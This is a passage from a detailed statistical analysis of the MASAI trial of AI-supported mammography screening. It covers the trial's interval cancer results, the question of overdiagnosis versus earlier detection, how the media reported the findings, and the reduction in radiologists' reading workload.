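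Non-inferiority trials are also sensitive to mistakes that make the groups more alike. In a superiority trial, such mistakes make success harder, but here they can make a worse method look acceptable. In MASAI, 398 women (0.4%) got the other group's type of reading. Cuzick and Sasieni recommend a second analysis restricted to participants who got the assigned treatment, while the European Medicines Agency advises against doing this by default. With so few women affected in MASAI, both analyses should give nearly the same answer. It is harder to rule out that radiologists applied what they learned from the AI when reading the control group's mammograms. If the AI procedure is really better, this would have hidden part of its benefit.

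### Why the trial needed 100,000 women

Interval cancers are rare, so even a very large trial records few of them, and MASAI recorded 175. The team based its sample size on the interval cancer rate in the existing programme and calculated that 100,000 women would give at least 80% power to show that the ratio was no higher than 1.2. Power is the probability that a trial will show non-inferiority when the new method meets the requirement, so at 80% power one such trial in five would fail to show it.

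Power also depends on how good the new method is, because a method that prevents many interval cancers is more likely to pass a non-inferiority test than one that only equals double reading. Lång and colleagues do not state what true ratio they assumed. If the two methods were equally good, the power would have been far below 80% at the rates MASAI recorded.

### The safety analysis at 80,000 women

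The team planned an interim analysis of cancers found at screening once 80,000 women had enrolled, so that it could check whether the procedure was missing many cancers without waiting years for the interval cancer count. The existing programme found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women. In the assumed worst case, single reading would reduce this to 3 per 1,000 in the AI group, and the team could then stop the trial. It calculated that 80,000 women would give more than 80% power to show that detection had not fallen that far.

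Radiologists found 244 cancers among 39,996 women in the AI group, or 6.1 per 1,000 (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 6.9), and 203 among 40,024 in the control group, or 5.1 per 1,000 (4.4 to 5.8). The AI group's rate was well above the minimum acceptable rate, and the trial continued. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052), and Lång and colleagues described the detection rates as similar.

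The minimum detection rate was low enough that the procedure would have passed at 4 cancers per 1,000 women, even though radiologists would then have missed a fifth of the cancers they normally find. The check also came late. The 80,000th woman enrolled at the end of July 2022, and the team had its first results on 20 September. By then, radiologists had read the mammograms of more than 40,000 women with AI support.

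As a safeguard before that, the clinic monitored the overall recall rate throughout the trial to make sure it did not drop below 2.1%, the average for the six months before the trial started. A fall could have meant that radiologists were missing cancers. But because the rate covered both groups, normal recalls in the control group could have partly masked a fall in the AI group.

When Lång and colleagues called the procedure safe in 2023, they meant that cancer detection at screening had not fallen sharply. They did not yet know how many cancers screening had missed in either group.

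### Three reports over three years

The team planned separate analyses for different outcomes and published them as the data became available.

| Report | Women analysed | Main subject | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lång and colleagues, 2023 | 80,020 | Safety: cancers found at screening | 244 | 203 |
| Hernström and colleagues, 2025 | 105,915 | Cancers found at screening, their type and stage | 338 | 262 |
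| Gommers and colleagues, 2026 | 105,915 | Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The 2025 report includes the women from the 2023 report, so its larger increase in detection updates the earlier figure rather than independently confirming it.

Recruitment ended on 7 December 2022, so the last women reached two years of follow-up in December 2024. The team allowed another six months for late diagnoses to reach the cancer registry. Lund University says all participants had completed follow-up "by December 2025", a year later than the recruitment dates imply. The Lancet published the main result in January 2026.

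### Funding and declared interests

The Swedish Cancer Society, the Confederation of Regional Cancer Centres and the Swedish government's fund for clinical research paid for the trial. Lund University also lists MAS Cancer as a funder. In the 2023 and 2025 reports, the researchers state that the funders had no role in the design, analysis or writing. ScreenPoint, the software's maker, is not among the funders, but the researchers thank it for technical support.

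Lång has served on an advisory board for Siemens Healthineers, a maker of medical imaging equipment, and has received a lecture fee from the drug company AstraZeneca. Solveig Hofvind, another investigator, heads the Norwegian screening programme at the Cancer Registry of Norway, which has a research agreement with ScreenPoint. The 2023 report lists this agreement, but the 2025 report lists competing interests only for Lång. Lång, Hofvind and Andersson also co-wrote the 2021 study of interval cancers with a ScreenPoint employee.

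Outside researchers can only partly check the results. The protocol and the statistical analysis plan are public, and the team offers aggregated data on reasonable request. Data protection rules prevent the team from publishing individual records, and the software's source code is a trade secret.

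## Whether interval cancers fell by 12%

By the end of follow-up, the AI group had 82 interval cancers and the control group had 93. The groups were almost the same size, with 53,043 and 52,872 women according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Gommers and colleagues report rates of 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18, p = 0.41). The AI group therefore had 12% fewer interval cancers, but it is less clear whether AI-supported reading caused the difference and whether another group of women could expect the same.

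### From two counts to a ratio

Even when nothing has changed, a count of rare events typically varies by chance by about its square root, which is called its standard error. For 93 cancers this is about 10. For the difference between 93 and 82, the standard error is the square root of their sum, 175, or about 13, which is larger than the observed difference of 11.

The published ratio and its confidence interval can be reproduced by hand:

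1. The rate in the AI group is 82 ÷ 53,043 = 0.001546. In the control group it is 93 ÷ 52,872 = 0.001759.
2. The ratio is 0.001546 ÷ 0.001759 = 0.879.
3. A ratio cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, so statisticians work with its natural logarithm, which varies more symmetrically. The logarithm of 0.879 is −0.129.
4. The standard error of this logarithm is approximately √(1/82 + 1/93) = 0.151.
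5. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −0.129 − 0.297 = −0.426 to −0.129 + 0.297 = 0.168.
6. Converting back from logarithms gives 0.65 and 1.18, the published limits.

The number of interval cancers in each group determines almost all of the uncertainty. The 105,000 women who had no interval cancer hardly affect it, so even a trial this large can give an imprecise estimate.

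### What the interval rules out

The upper limit of the confidence interval, 1.18, is below the trial's non-inferiority margin of 1.20, so AI-supported reading met the test for non-inferiority. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish a reduction. The data are reasonably compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

The trial's best single estimate is still a ratio of 0.88, so it would be just as wrong to say that it found AI to have no effect on interval cancers. Given these data, someone who started with no opinion about the ratio would put the probability of some reduction at about 80%, and the probability of an increase of more than 10% at about 7%. Few people start with no opinion, however. The poor record of older detection software and the removal of the second reader are reasons to expect less benefit, while the retrospective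 tests of newer software are reasons to expect more.

In absolute terms, the AI group had 2.1 fewer interval cancers per 10,000 women, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from 7 fewer to 3 more. About 780,000 women attend screening in Sweden each year. If the MASAI difference applied to all of them, there would be about 170 fewer interval cancers per year of screening, with a confidence interval from 550 fewer to 220 more.

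### How close the trial came to failing its test

The trial would have failed to show non-inferiority if the AI group had had two more interval cancers, 84 instead of 82. With 84, the same approximation gives an upper limit of 1.209, which is outside the margin. With 83, it gives 1.196, just inside the margin. Two fewer cancers in the control group would also have changed the result, as would a single cancer occurring in the AI group instead of the control group.

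A late entry in the cancer registry could make a difference of that size. But the evidence would barely have changed, because the range of possibilities is almost the same with an upper limit of 1.21 as with 1.18. The closeness is mainly a reason not to rely on the label "non-inferior" by itself. The trial provides fairly good evidence that any increase in interval cancers is smaller than 20%, but not enough evidence for a programme that could tolerate only a 10% increase.

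The calculation also shows that the 12% figure and the non-inferiority finding are not independent. With only 93 interval cancers in the control group, the trial could show non-inferiority only if the AI group had 83 or fewer, an apparent reduction of at least 11%. Equal numbers in both groups would have failed, with an upper limit of about 1.33.

### What a trial of this size could detect

The table shows how often a trial like MASAI would succeed, depending on the true effect of AI-supported reading. Its figures are rough calculations from the published counts, not the trial team's own, and assume 93 interval cancers in the control group.

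| True effect on interval cancers | Chance of showing non-inferiority | Chance of showing a reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% more | 2.5% | under 1% |
| 10% more | 9% | under 1% |
| No difference | 24% | 2.5% |
| 12% fewer | 53% | 13% |
| 19% fewer | 72% | 27% |
| 37% fewer | 97% | 79% |

If the two methods were equally good, the trial would have had only about a one-in-four chance of showing non-inferiority. Lång and colleagues had planned for at least 80% power. At the rates MASAI recorded, the trial would have had 80% power if AI-supported reading prevented about 23% of interval cancers. If there were no true difference, 80% power would require about 270,000 women per group.

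For 80% power to detect a true reduction of 12%, the control group would have needed about 174 interval cancers, nearly twice as many as it had. The team based its calculation on the interval cancer rate in the existing programme, which may have been higher than the rate in the trial, but that cannot plausibly explain the whole difference. The team therefore probably assumed a substantial benefit from the AI when it planned the sample size.

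Although the test had low power, the trial's pass is real evidence against a 20% increase in interval cancers, because a method that caused such an increase would pass only 2.5% of the time. The pass is much weaker evidence about smaller effects. The chance of passing is 24% if the methods are equally good and 9% if AI-supported reading causes 10% more interval cancers, so a single pass favours the first possibility without ruling out the second.

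MASAI had even less chance of showing a reduction. That would have required 68 or fewer interval cancers in the AI group, 27% fewer than in the control group. The 2021 study of an earlier version of the software suggested that the software could help radiologists catch at most 19% of interval cancers. Even if radiologists had caught all of these and missed no additional cancers without a second reader, the trial would have had about a one-in-four chance of showing a reduction.

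Confirming a true 12% reduction would take a far larger trial. The usual sample-size formula for 80% power is 7.84 times the sum of the two rates, divided by the square of their difference. With rates of 0.00155 and 0.00176, this gives 7.84 × 0.00331 ÷ 0.00021², or roughly 590,000 women per group. Such a trial would be 11 times the size of MASAI and would need about as many women as attend screening in all of Sweden in a year and a half.

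### Large, invasive and aggressive interval cancers

The percentage reductions are larger for the more dangerous kinds of interval cancer. Gommers and colleagues report that the AI group had fewer invasive cancers, fewer at stage T2 or above (mostly tumours wider than 2 cm) and fewer of the "non-luminal A" subtypes.

Invasive cancers have grown out of the milk ducts or lobules into the surrounding tissue, and can spread from there. Luminal A cancers respond to hormones, usually grow slowly and have the best outlook. Non-luminal A cancers are the rest: luminal B, which also responds to hormones but grows faster; HER2-positive, which makes too much of a protein that drives growth; and triple-negative. Lund University calls the whole group "aggressive subtypes", but more than half of these cancers were luminal B, and only about a quarter were triple negative. *Large Mammography Study Suggests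 Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) gives the count for each subtype.

The intervals below are approximate and calculated the same way as for the main result. The in situ counts are the totals minus the invasive cancers.

| Interval cancers | AI group | Control group | Ratio (approximate 95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82 | 93 | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |
| Invasive | 75 | 89 | 0.84 (0.62 to 1.14) |
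| In situ | 7 | 4 | 1.74 (0.51 to 5.96) |
| Stage T2 or above | 38 | 48 | 0.79 (0.52 to 1.21) |
| Non-luminal A | 43 | 59 | 0.73 (0.49 to 1.08) |
| Luminal B | 23 | 30 | 0.76 (0.44 to 1.32) |
| Triple negative | 12 | 16 | 0.75 (0.35 to 1.58) |

Every confidence interval includes 1. The non-luminal A cancers come closest to a clear difference, with a p-value of about 0.11, compared with about 0.27 for both invasive cancers and those at stage T2 or above. When researchers compare several categories, chance quite often produces at least one p-value this low. For cancers at stage T2 or above, the upper limit of 1.21 would not meet the 20% margin that the team set for interval cancers as a whole.

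Gommers and colleagues introduce these counts with the word "descriptively", meaning that the numbers describe what happened in the trial and do not test a hypothesis. The trial's size was chosen for the total number of interval cancers, and each category contains fewer. The trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)*, does list the type, size and stage of interval cancers among the planned outcomes, but it does not specify a cut-off at T2 or a non-luminal A group.

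### Whether the consistent direction is evidence

Gommers and colleagues describe the trial's outcomes as "consistently favourable", citing the non-inferior interval cancer rate, fewer cancers with unfavourable characteristics, and higher sensitivity with the same specificity. Lång told Allegretto that the findings suggest a shift towards earlier detection of clinically relevant cancers, and that this explains why fewer aggressive or advanced cancers appeared between screenings.

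AI-supported screening could plausibly have reduced interval cancers. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. If some of these would otherwise have surfaced within two years, there should be fewer interval cancers. The 12% reduction is also below the theoretical maximum of 19%, so it is not suspiciously large.

The agreement between the four categories is weaker evidence than it seems, because they overlap. A 3 cm triple-negative tumour counts as an interval cancer, an invasive cancer, a large cancer and a non-luminal A cancer. One more such tumour in the control group shifts all four comparisons in the AI's favour. If the comparisons were independent and the two screening methods equally good, all four would favour the AI one time in 16. Allowing for the overlap, the chance is roughly 30%. That estimate assumes large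 tumours are no more likely than other invasive ones to be non-luminal A. If they are more likely, the categories overlap more and the chance is higher.

Including the remaining cancers also makes the pattern less uniform. Excluding tumours at stage T2 or above leaves 44 interval cancers in the AI group and 45 in the control group. Excluding non-luminal A cancers leaves 39 in the AI group and 34 in the control group. This could mean that AI-supported reading mainly prevents the dangerous interval cancers, which would make it more valuable than a uniform 12% reduction would be. Non-luminal A cancers made up 52% of interval cancers in the AI group and 63% in the control group, but the p-value for that difference is about 0.14.

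Sensitivity differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.031), but most of that difference comes from the additional cancers found at screening. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity would still have been 78% in the AI group, compared with 74% in the control group. The difference in sensitivity is therefore weak evidence that interval cancers fell.

Lång told Allegretto that the team is examining which interval cancers had been missed and whether they were visible in retrospect, which could test the explanation more directly. If AI-supported reading prevents interval cancers, the AI group should have fewer visible ones and about the same number of invisible ones. A gap mainly among the invisible cancers would point to chance. The reviewers would need to work without knowing which group each woman was in, since hindsight already affects how they classify these images.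 If 39% of the control group's interval cancers showed at least minimal signs, as in the 2021 study, that group would have only about 36 visible ones. Even if the entire difference of 11 fell among the visible cancers, the confidence interval for the ratio between the groups would still include 1.

### How the result was reported

The paper's wording about the main outcome is mostly careful. Its abstract describes the interval cancer rate as non-inferior, not lower, and its discussion, as quoted by Hall, says the study "was not powered to show superiority". But the same sentence also suggests "a potential clinical benefit". A larger trial might equally have shown no difference or a small increase, though a reader could take this phrase to mean that it would have proved a reduction.

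In The Lancet's press release, Lång said that AI-supported screening improves early detection, "which led to fewer aggressive or advanced cancers diagnosed in between screenings". This is a causal claim, but the paper reports the difference only descriptively. Lund University's announcement has a headline about fewer missed cancers and gives the interval cancer counts of 82 and 93, but no confidence interval or p-value. It also reports 19% fewer large cancers, whereas the published counts of 38 and 48 give 21%.

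Most news reports repeated the 12% as an established effect:

- AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* puts the claim in its headline.
- ScreenPoint Medical's *MASAI RCT* (2026), from the maker of the software, says that its product "contributed to a 12% reduction".
- Hall's first article says that AI "preferentially reduced" aggressive interval cancers, although neither the reduction nor the preference is statistically clear.
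- Hall's later article, *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (2026), refers to "significant decreases" in interval cancer rates. In the statistical sense, this is wrong.

Other reports changed the meaning of the result. Burge (2026), in *AI-supported breast screening improves cancer detection rate*, presents the 12% as a fall in women's overall chance of a breast cancer diagnosis after screening, but the figure excludes cancers found by screening. When those are included, 420 women in the AI group and 355 in the control group were diagnosed, so a diagnosis was more likely with AI. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* calls MASAI the first demonstration that AI improves outcomes for breast cancer patients, but the trial has published no survival data. In the same article, Lång is more cautious, saying that patients will probably benefit if screening can lower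 the number of interval cancers.

Allegretto reports the p-value of 0.41 but still writes that AI reduces interval cancers by 12%. The headline, however, is that AI finds more interval cancers. The accompanying table mislabels the numbers of invasive interval cancers, 75 and 89, as rates per 1,000 women, which would mean that 7 to 9% of participants developed one.

Coverage of the result seems to have varied with the audience. On 30 January, HealthDay's *AI-assisted mammograms catch more hard-to-detect breast cancers, clinical trial shows* (2026) reported a 12% reduction to general readers. A week later, the same news service published a version for professionals, *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026), with the formal finding of non-inferiority in its headline. The ASCO Post, written for cancer specialists, also led with non-inferiority.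 The clinical reference service epocrates concluded that the AI procedure may be a viable alternative to double reading, which fits the evidence better than a claim that it prevents interval cancers.

Outside experts were mostly positive and said little about statistical uncertainty. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain that the 12% was a "clinically relevant improvement". He listed limitations, including the use of a single country and a single AI system, but not the possibility that the difference was due to chance. Wendie Berg, a radiologist at the University of Pittsburgh, told Hall that the results were "favorable by every metric", but noted that the trial covered only one round of screening. Stamatia Destounis, who chairs the American College of Radiology's Breast Imaging Commission, said the smaller number of aggressive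 and advanced interval cancers was important "if this trend is identified in long-term studies".

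## The extra cancers found at screening: earlier detection or overdiagnosis

Hernström and colleagues reported that radiologists found 338 cancers at screening among 53,043 women in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000) and 262 among 52,872 in the control group (5.0 per 1,000). The ratio of the two rates is 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51, p = 0.0021), so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The effect of the 76 extra diagnoses on the women who received them is less certain. Some probably had a dangerous tumour removed a year or two sooner, while others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them.

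### More cancers, hardly any more false alarms

| | AI group | Control group | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.09%) | 1,027 (1.94%) | 1.08 (0.99 to 1.17) |
| Recalls that led to a cancer diagnosis | 338 | 262 | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| False positives | 772 (1.46%) | 765 (1.45%) | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |
| Share of recalls that proved to be cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% | 1.19 (1.04 to 1.37) |

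The AI group had 83 more recalls, 76 more cancers and 7 more false positives than the control group. That is far fewer extra recalls for each extra cancer than in the study of 99,013 women described earlier, where the second radiologist added 612 recalls to find 82 more cancers. The 7 is a net figure, so the AI may have prompted some needless recalls and prevented others. The difference in false positives could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 fewer to 80 more.

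A low number of false positives does not indicate how much overdiagnosis there is, although people often confuse the two, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. After a false positive, a woman has further tests and learns that she does not have cancer. Overdiagnosis means finding a real cancer, confirmed under the microscope, that would never have caused symptoms or death. The woman usually has surgery, and neither she nor her doctors can ever find out that she did not need it. Her case improves the trial's results by raising the detection rate, the sensitivity and the share of recalls that proved to be cancer.

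### What kinds of cancer they were

Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive (270 in the AI group compared with 217 in the control group, ratio 1.24, 95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.48) and 23 were in situ (68 compared with 45, ratio 1.51, 1.03 to 2.19). In situ cancers made up 30% of the extra cancers, compared with 17% of the control group's screen-detected cancers.

The extra invasive cancers were mostly small. The AI group had 53 more invasive cancers overall, with 58 more at stage T1 (no wider than 2 cm) and 5 fewer that were larger or had no recorded size. It also had 46 more that had not spread to the lymph nodes, where breast cancer usually spreads first. Women with such tumours do very well. Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues (2026), in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, cite American data in which five-year relative survival was 99% for localised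 breast cancer and 91% for all stages combined.

Those survival figures overstate the benefit of early detection, though. If a woman will die in 2030 whatever her doctors do, diagnosing her cancer in 2024 instead of 2026 increases her measured survival from four years to six. Diagnosing harmless cancers raises the average further, because nobody dies of them.

Subtype is a better guide to how a tumour would have behaved. The AI group had 21 more cancers of the non-luminal A subtypes, which tend to grow faster. The remaining 32 or so of the 53 extra invasive cancers were luminal A or had no recorded subtype. In Lund University's announcement, *AI-supported breast cancer screening*, Lång said that the additional cancers included "relatively more aggressive" ones that are particularly important to find early. The announcement also describes the 270 and 217 invasive cancers as "early-stage",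 but these counts include invasive cancers of every size.

Pathologists grade in situ cancers from I to III by how abnormal the cell nuclei look. Grade III is the most likely to become invasive, while grade I may stay unchanged for decades. The AI group had 12 more grade III cancers but no increase in grade I, so the other 11 or so extra cancers were grade II or ungraded. If the AI had mainly flagged trivial abnormalities, grade I should have increased most. This is the best evidence in the detection results against large-scale overdiagnosis. It is indirect, because some high-grade in situ cancers never become invasive, and a woman in her seventies may die of something else first.

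### Sixty-five more cancers in total

Random assignment should have given the two groups nearly the same number of women with breast cancer. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, so roughly 76 fewer should appear later. During follow-up, the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, which left it with 65 more diagnoses. The intervals in the table are approximate and were calculated from the published counts.

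| Type of cancer | Found at screening (AI / control) | Interval (AI / control) | Total (AI / control) | Ratio of totals (approximate 95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 338 / 262 | 82 / 93 | 420 / 355 | 1.18 (1.02 to 1.36) |
| Invasive | 270 / 217 | 75 / 89 | 345 / 306 | 1.12 (0.96 to 1.31) |
| In situ | 68 / 45 | 7 / 4 | 75 / 49 | 1.53 (1.06 to 2.19) |

The AI-supported group had 53 more invasive cancers found at screening than the control group and 14 fewer afterwards, and the invasive totals are compatible with no real difference between the groups. The extra in situ cancers found at screening were not offset by fewer afterwards. They account for 26 of the 65 extra cancers overall, even though in situ cancers are much rarer than invasive ones.

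Extra detection can be matched by a similar fall in interval cancers. In the European Commission's pooled studies, adding a second reader raised detection by 8%, or 4 to 5 cancers per 10,000 women at typical rates, alongside about 5 fewer interval cancers per 10,000 mammograms. The two figures come from partly different studies, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the second reader mostly found cancers that would otherwise have been diagnosed before the next screening. In MASAI, the AI group had 7 extra screen-detected cancers for each fewer interval cancer.

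### Lead time, overdiagnosis or chance

If lead time explains the extra cancers, radiologists in the AI group found cancers that standard reading would have found later. Suppose a woman has a slow-growing tumour that is faintly visible in 2021. With AI support, the radiologist recalls her, and her cancer is counted as screen-detected. With standard reading, both radiologists miss the tumour, she notices nothing, and a radiologist finds it at her next screening in 2023. The control group's count has closed by then, so it doesn't include her cancer.

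Dutch data suggest that this is common. *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis* found that 26.6% of women diagnosed with breast cancer in a programme with screening every two years had a delayed diagnosis. In 62% of these cases, one screening missed the cancer and the next found it. If the extra MASAI cancers would otherwise have followed the same pattern, at most 38% of the 76, or about 29, would have become interval cancers. The observed difference of 11 is smaller, but its confidence interval runs from roughly 37 fewer interval cancers to 15 more, so lead time alone could explain the extra cancers.

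The Dutch study also shows why lead time benefits some women more than others. Women whose missed cancer was diagnosed between screenings had the highest mastectomy rate and the poorest survival. Cancers that cause no symptoms before the next screening are less dangerous on average, so finding them two years earlier probably helps less.

Overdiagnosis would mean that some of the extra cancers would never have come to light without the AI. They might have grown too slowly or stopped growing, or the women might have died of other causes first. Wang and colleagues report that estimates of how often this happens in ordinary screening range from about 10% to more than 50%, depending on method. The UK Independent Panel Review, which Bertolaccini and colleagues cite, estimated 11 to 19%. Oleg Blyuss of Queen Mary University of London and colleagues put the figure lower, at 3.7% of screen-detected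 cancers in the British programme, as Allegretto reports in *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening*.

All these figures compare screening with no screening. In MASAI both groups attended screening, so any overdiagnosis in the surplus would add to the overdiagnosis that standard reading already causes. If all 65 surplus cancers were overdiagnosed, they would make up 19% of the AI group's screen-detected cancers, or 1.2 per 1,000 women screened. That is an extreme assumption because it attributes none of the surplus to lead time.

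The third possibility is that the AI group included more women with cancer by chance. If the groups differed only by chance, a gap of 65 or more cancers in either direction would occur about one time in 45. The confidence interval for the gap is about 10 to 120 cancers, so the true gap could be much smaller than 65. But if the AI group had more disease, it should also have had more interval cancers, and it had fewer.

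The explanations lead to different expectations for the next screening round, provided that radiologists then read both groups' mammograms in the standard way.

| Explanation of the surplus | Cancers in the AI group at the next round | Total over both rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Fewer than in the control group | The gap closes |
| Overdiagnosis | About as many | Most of the gap remains |
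| Chance | About as many | The gap remains, but similar trials do not show it |

The extra cancers are more likely to reflect a mixture of earlier detection and overdiagnosis than either alone. The fast-growing and high-grade tumours best fit earlier detection. The luminal A cancers could be either, since a slow-growing tumour that would not cause symptoms before the next screening looks much like one that would never cause them. The in situ cancers are the most likely to include overdiagnosis, because they had the largest proportional increase and in situ interval cancers did not fall.

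Bertolaccini and colleagues, a European expert panel, are more confident. Most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and node-negative, and the panel concludes that this suggests "a genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis". But a harmless invasive cancer would also be small and node-negative, so these features cannot distinguish benefit from overdiagnosis. The 33 non-luminal A or grade III cancers among the 76 extra cancers are better evidence for the panel's view.

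### Why higher sensitivity does not settle the question

Sensitivity was 80.5% (95% confidence interval 76.4 to 84.2) in the AI group and 73.8% (68.9 to 78.3) in the control group (p = 0.031), while specificity was the same in both. Gommers and colleagues describe the gain as consistent across age groups and levels of breast density. Dense breasts contain more glandular and fibrous tissue, which looks white on a mammogram and can hide a tumour.

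| Sensitivity | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Invasive cancers | 78.3% | 70.9% |
| In situ cancers | 90.7% | 91.8% |
| Women with extremely dense breasts | 71.1% | 60.0% |

The figures for extremely dense breasts come from Hall, who calls the 11-point gain a notable benefit. Only a minority of women have such breasts, so the comparison is based on few cancers, and the true gain could easily be much smaller or larger. Still, the result gives no sign that the procedure fails where mammograms are hardest to read.

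Sensitivity can be misleading for in situ cancers because it counts only cancers that are eventually diagnosed. These cancers rarely cause symptoms, so few of those missed at screening are later diagnosed as interval cancers. Sensitivity for in situ cancers was slightly lower in the AI group, even though its radiologists found 51% more of them. In the control group it was 91.8%, or 45 of the 49 diagnosed. If the control group really had as many in situ cancers as the AI group, at least 75, its radiologists found no more than 60% of them.

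The same weakness means that sensitivity can rise through overdiagnosis alone. The control group had 262 screen-detected cancers and 93 interval cancers, so its sensitivity was 262 ÷ 355 = 73.8%. If its radiologists had also found 65 harmless cancers, sensitivity would have been 327 ÷ 420 = 77.9%, although the same 93 women would still have had interval cancers and nobody would have been better off. This increase is about 60% of the gain seen in the AI group. The remaining 2.6 percentage points correspond to the 11 fewer interval cancers, the part of the result that chance could explain.

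The example does not show that overdiagnosis happened, since finding 65 cancers one round early would raise sensitivity by the same amount. A programme that wants to know whether women benefit should therefore look directly at interval and advanced cancers.

### The precedent of tomosynthesis

Researchers have faced the same question about extra cancers before, with breast tomosynthesis, also called 3D mammography. The machine takes X-ray images from several angles and a computer combines them into thin slices, so overlapping tissue is less likely to hide a tumour. Unlike the AI, tomosynthesis gives radiologists new information about the breast.

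*Interval breast cancer rates for tomosynthesis vs mammography population screening* (Libesman, Li and colleagues, 2024) combined ten prospective studies, three of them randomised. Tomosynthesis found 42% more cancers than standard digital mammography (ratio 1.42, 95% confidence interval 1.30 to 1.55), or 24 more per 10,000 screens. Interval cancers fell by only 3 per 10,000, and the confidence interval for the ratio included 1 (0.84, 0.68 to 1.04). Screening therefore found about 8 more cancers for every one fewer interval cancer, close to the 7 in MASAI. The effect on sensitivity was also similar to that in MASAI. *Impact of digital breast tomosynthesis on screening performance and interval cancer rates* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimated sensitivity at 86% for tomosynthesis and 80% for digital mammography.

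Libesman and colleagues found a clearer fall in interval cancers when they left out three studies whose comparison groups came from another period or region, where the underlying cancer rate may have differed. In the other seven, there were 28% fewer interval cancers with tomosynthesis (ratio 0.72, 0.58 to 0.89), or 5.5 fewer per 10,000. They chose this comparison after seeing the data and call it exploratory. In one of the seven, four radiologists read the tomosynthesis images but only two read the standard ones. They conclude that some of the extra detection may be overdiagnosis, but probably not all of it.

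The largest recent test is TOSYMA, a German randomised trial of nearly 100,000 women aged 50 to 70. In its first results, reported in 2022, screening with tomosynthesis detected about 48% more invasive cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *DBT plus synthesized mammo has higher cancer detection rate*. The follow-up results appeared in The Lancet Oncology on 9 October 2026. CURE's *3D vs. Standard Mammograms* (2026) reports that the rate of invasive interval cancers over two years was 24% lower with tomosynthesis, but the difference was not statistically significant. TOSYMA was about the size of MASAI and had a larger increase in detection and a larger apparent fall in interval cancers, but in both trials the fall could have been due to chance.

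Other tomosynthesis studies offer some evidence of lead time. In a randomised trial in Reggio Emilia, Italy, tomosynthesis found slow-growing invasive cancers that conventional images might not have revealed for another three years, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Italian study lends support to digital breast tomosynthesis*. These cancers would look like overdiagnosis in a trial with only two years of follow-up. Tomosynthesis also found many fast-growing cancers early in women under 50 and those with dense breasts, so how often extra detection is useful may depend on age.

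In Verona, 32,870 women had a first screening with tomosynthesis. AuntMinnie's *DBT detects more early-stage breast cancers than mammo* reports that at repeat screening, tomosynthesis found more cancers than digital mammography but fewer at stage II or higher. The Italian researchers took this as a sign that tomosynthesis catches cancers that might soon become advanced.

More sensitive imaging can clearly reduce interval cancers. Wang and colleagues report that adding magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to mammography halved the interval cancer rate in women with extremely dense breasts, from about 5.0 to 2.5 per 1,000 screens. It also produced about 80 false positives per 1,000. MRI reveals tumours that do not appear on a mammogram, whereas the AI analyses only the mammogram.

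Better technology does not guarantee even a small fall in the interval cancer rate. *The impact of the BreastScreen NSW transition from film to digital mammography* found that the rate rose from 2.56 to 2.84 per 1,000 screens when New South Wales replaced film with digital mammography. The two rates come from different years, so other changes may have contributed to the rise.

### What the next round could show

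The MASAI team does not appear to have published any second-round results as of early December 2026. Lång told Allegretto in January that the team plans to study the next screening round and the longer-term effect on advanced cancers. Most second-round examinations should already have taken place, since the last participants joined in December 2022.

If lead time explains the whole surplus, the second round could show this fairly clearly. If radiologists again find 262 cancers in the control group, the AI group should have about 197, a gap roughly three times its standard error. If only half the surplus is lead time, the gap would be about 32, which chance could easily hide or produce. Some slow-growing cancers found early with AI would otherwise have been detected only after the second round, so a small deficit in that round would not prove that the rest of the surplus was overdiagnosis.

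The result will also depend on how radiologists read the second-round mammograms. If they use AI support for both groups, they may find the same kinds of harmless cancers in the control group that they found in the AI group two years earlier. The two groups' totals would then converge even if all the extra cancers were overdiagnosed. This could also happen with standard reading, though to a lesser extent, as harmless tumours grow large enough for radiologists to notice.

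A fall in advanced cancers would be more convincing evidence of earlier detection, because finding extra harmless tumours cannot produce one. The TMIST trial, which has enrolled more than 108,000 women, compares the risk of advanced breast cancer with 2D and 3D mammography (tomosynthesis). According to ECOG-ACRIN's *More than 108,000 women across the world joined the TMIST breast cancer screening trial*, the main results may appear as early as 2028. The nearest equivalent in MASAI's first round is the number of large interval cancers, which was too small to show whether the procedure prevents them.

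## Radiologists' workload, reliance on the AI, and cost

The reduction in reading is the least disputed result of MASAI. Hernström and colleagues counted 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the control group, a reduction of 44.2%. Each examination averaged 1.15 readings with AI and 2.07 without. It is harder to say how many hours this saves, whether radiologists come to trust the software too much, and whether using it lowers a programme's costs.

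### Where the 44% comes from

The saving comes almost entirely from the triage rule, which assigns a second reader only to examinations that score 10 and to the few that the software cannot score. The published totals also include consensus meetings, and the parts add up to within a few dozen readings of those totals.

| Readings | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| First reading of every examination | 53,043 | 52,872 |
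| Second reading | 4,168 | 52,872 |
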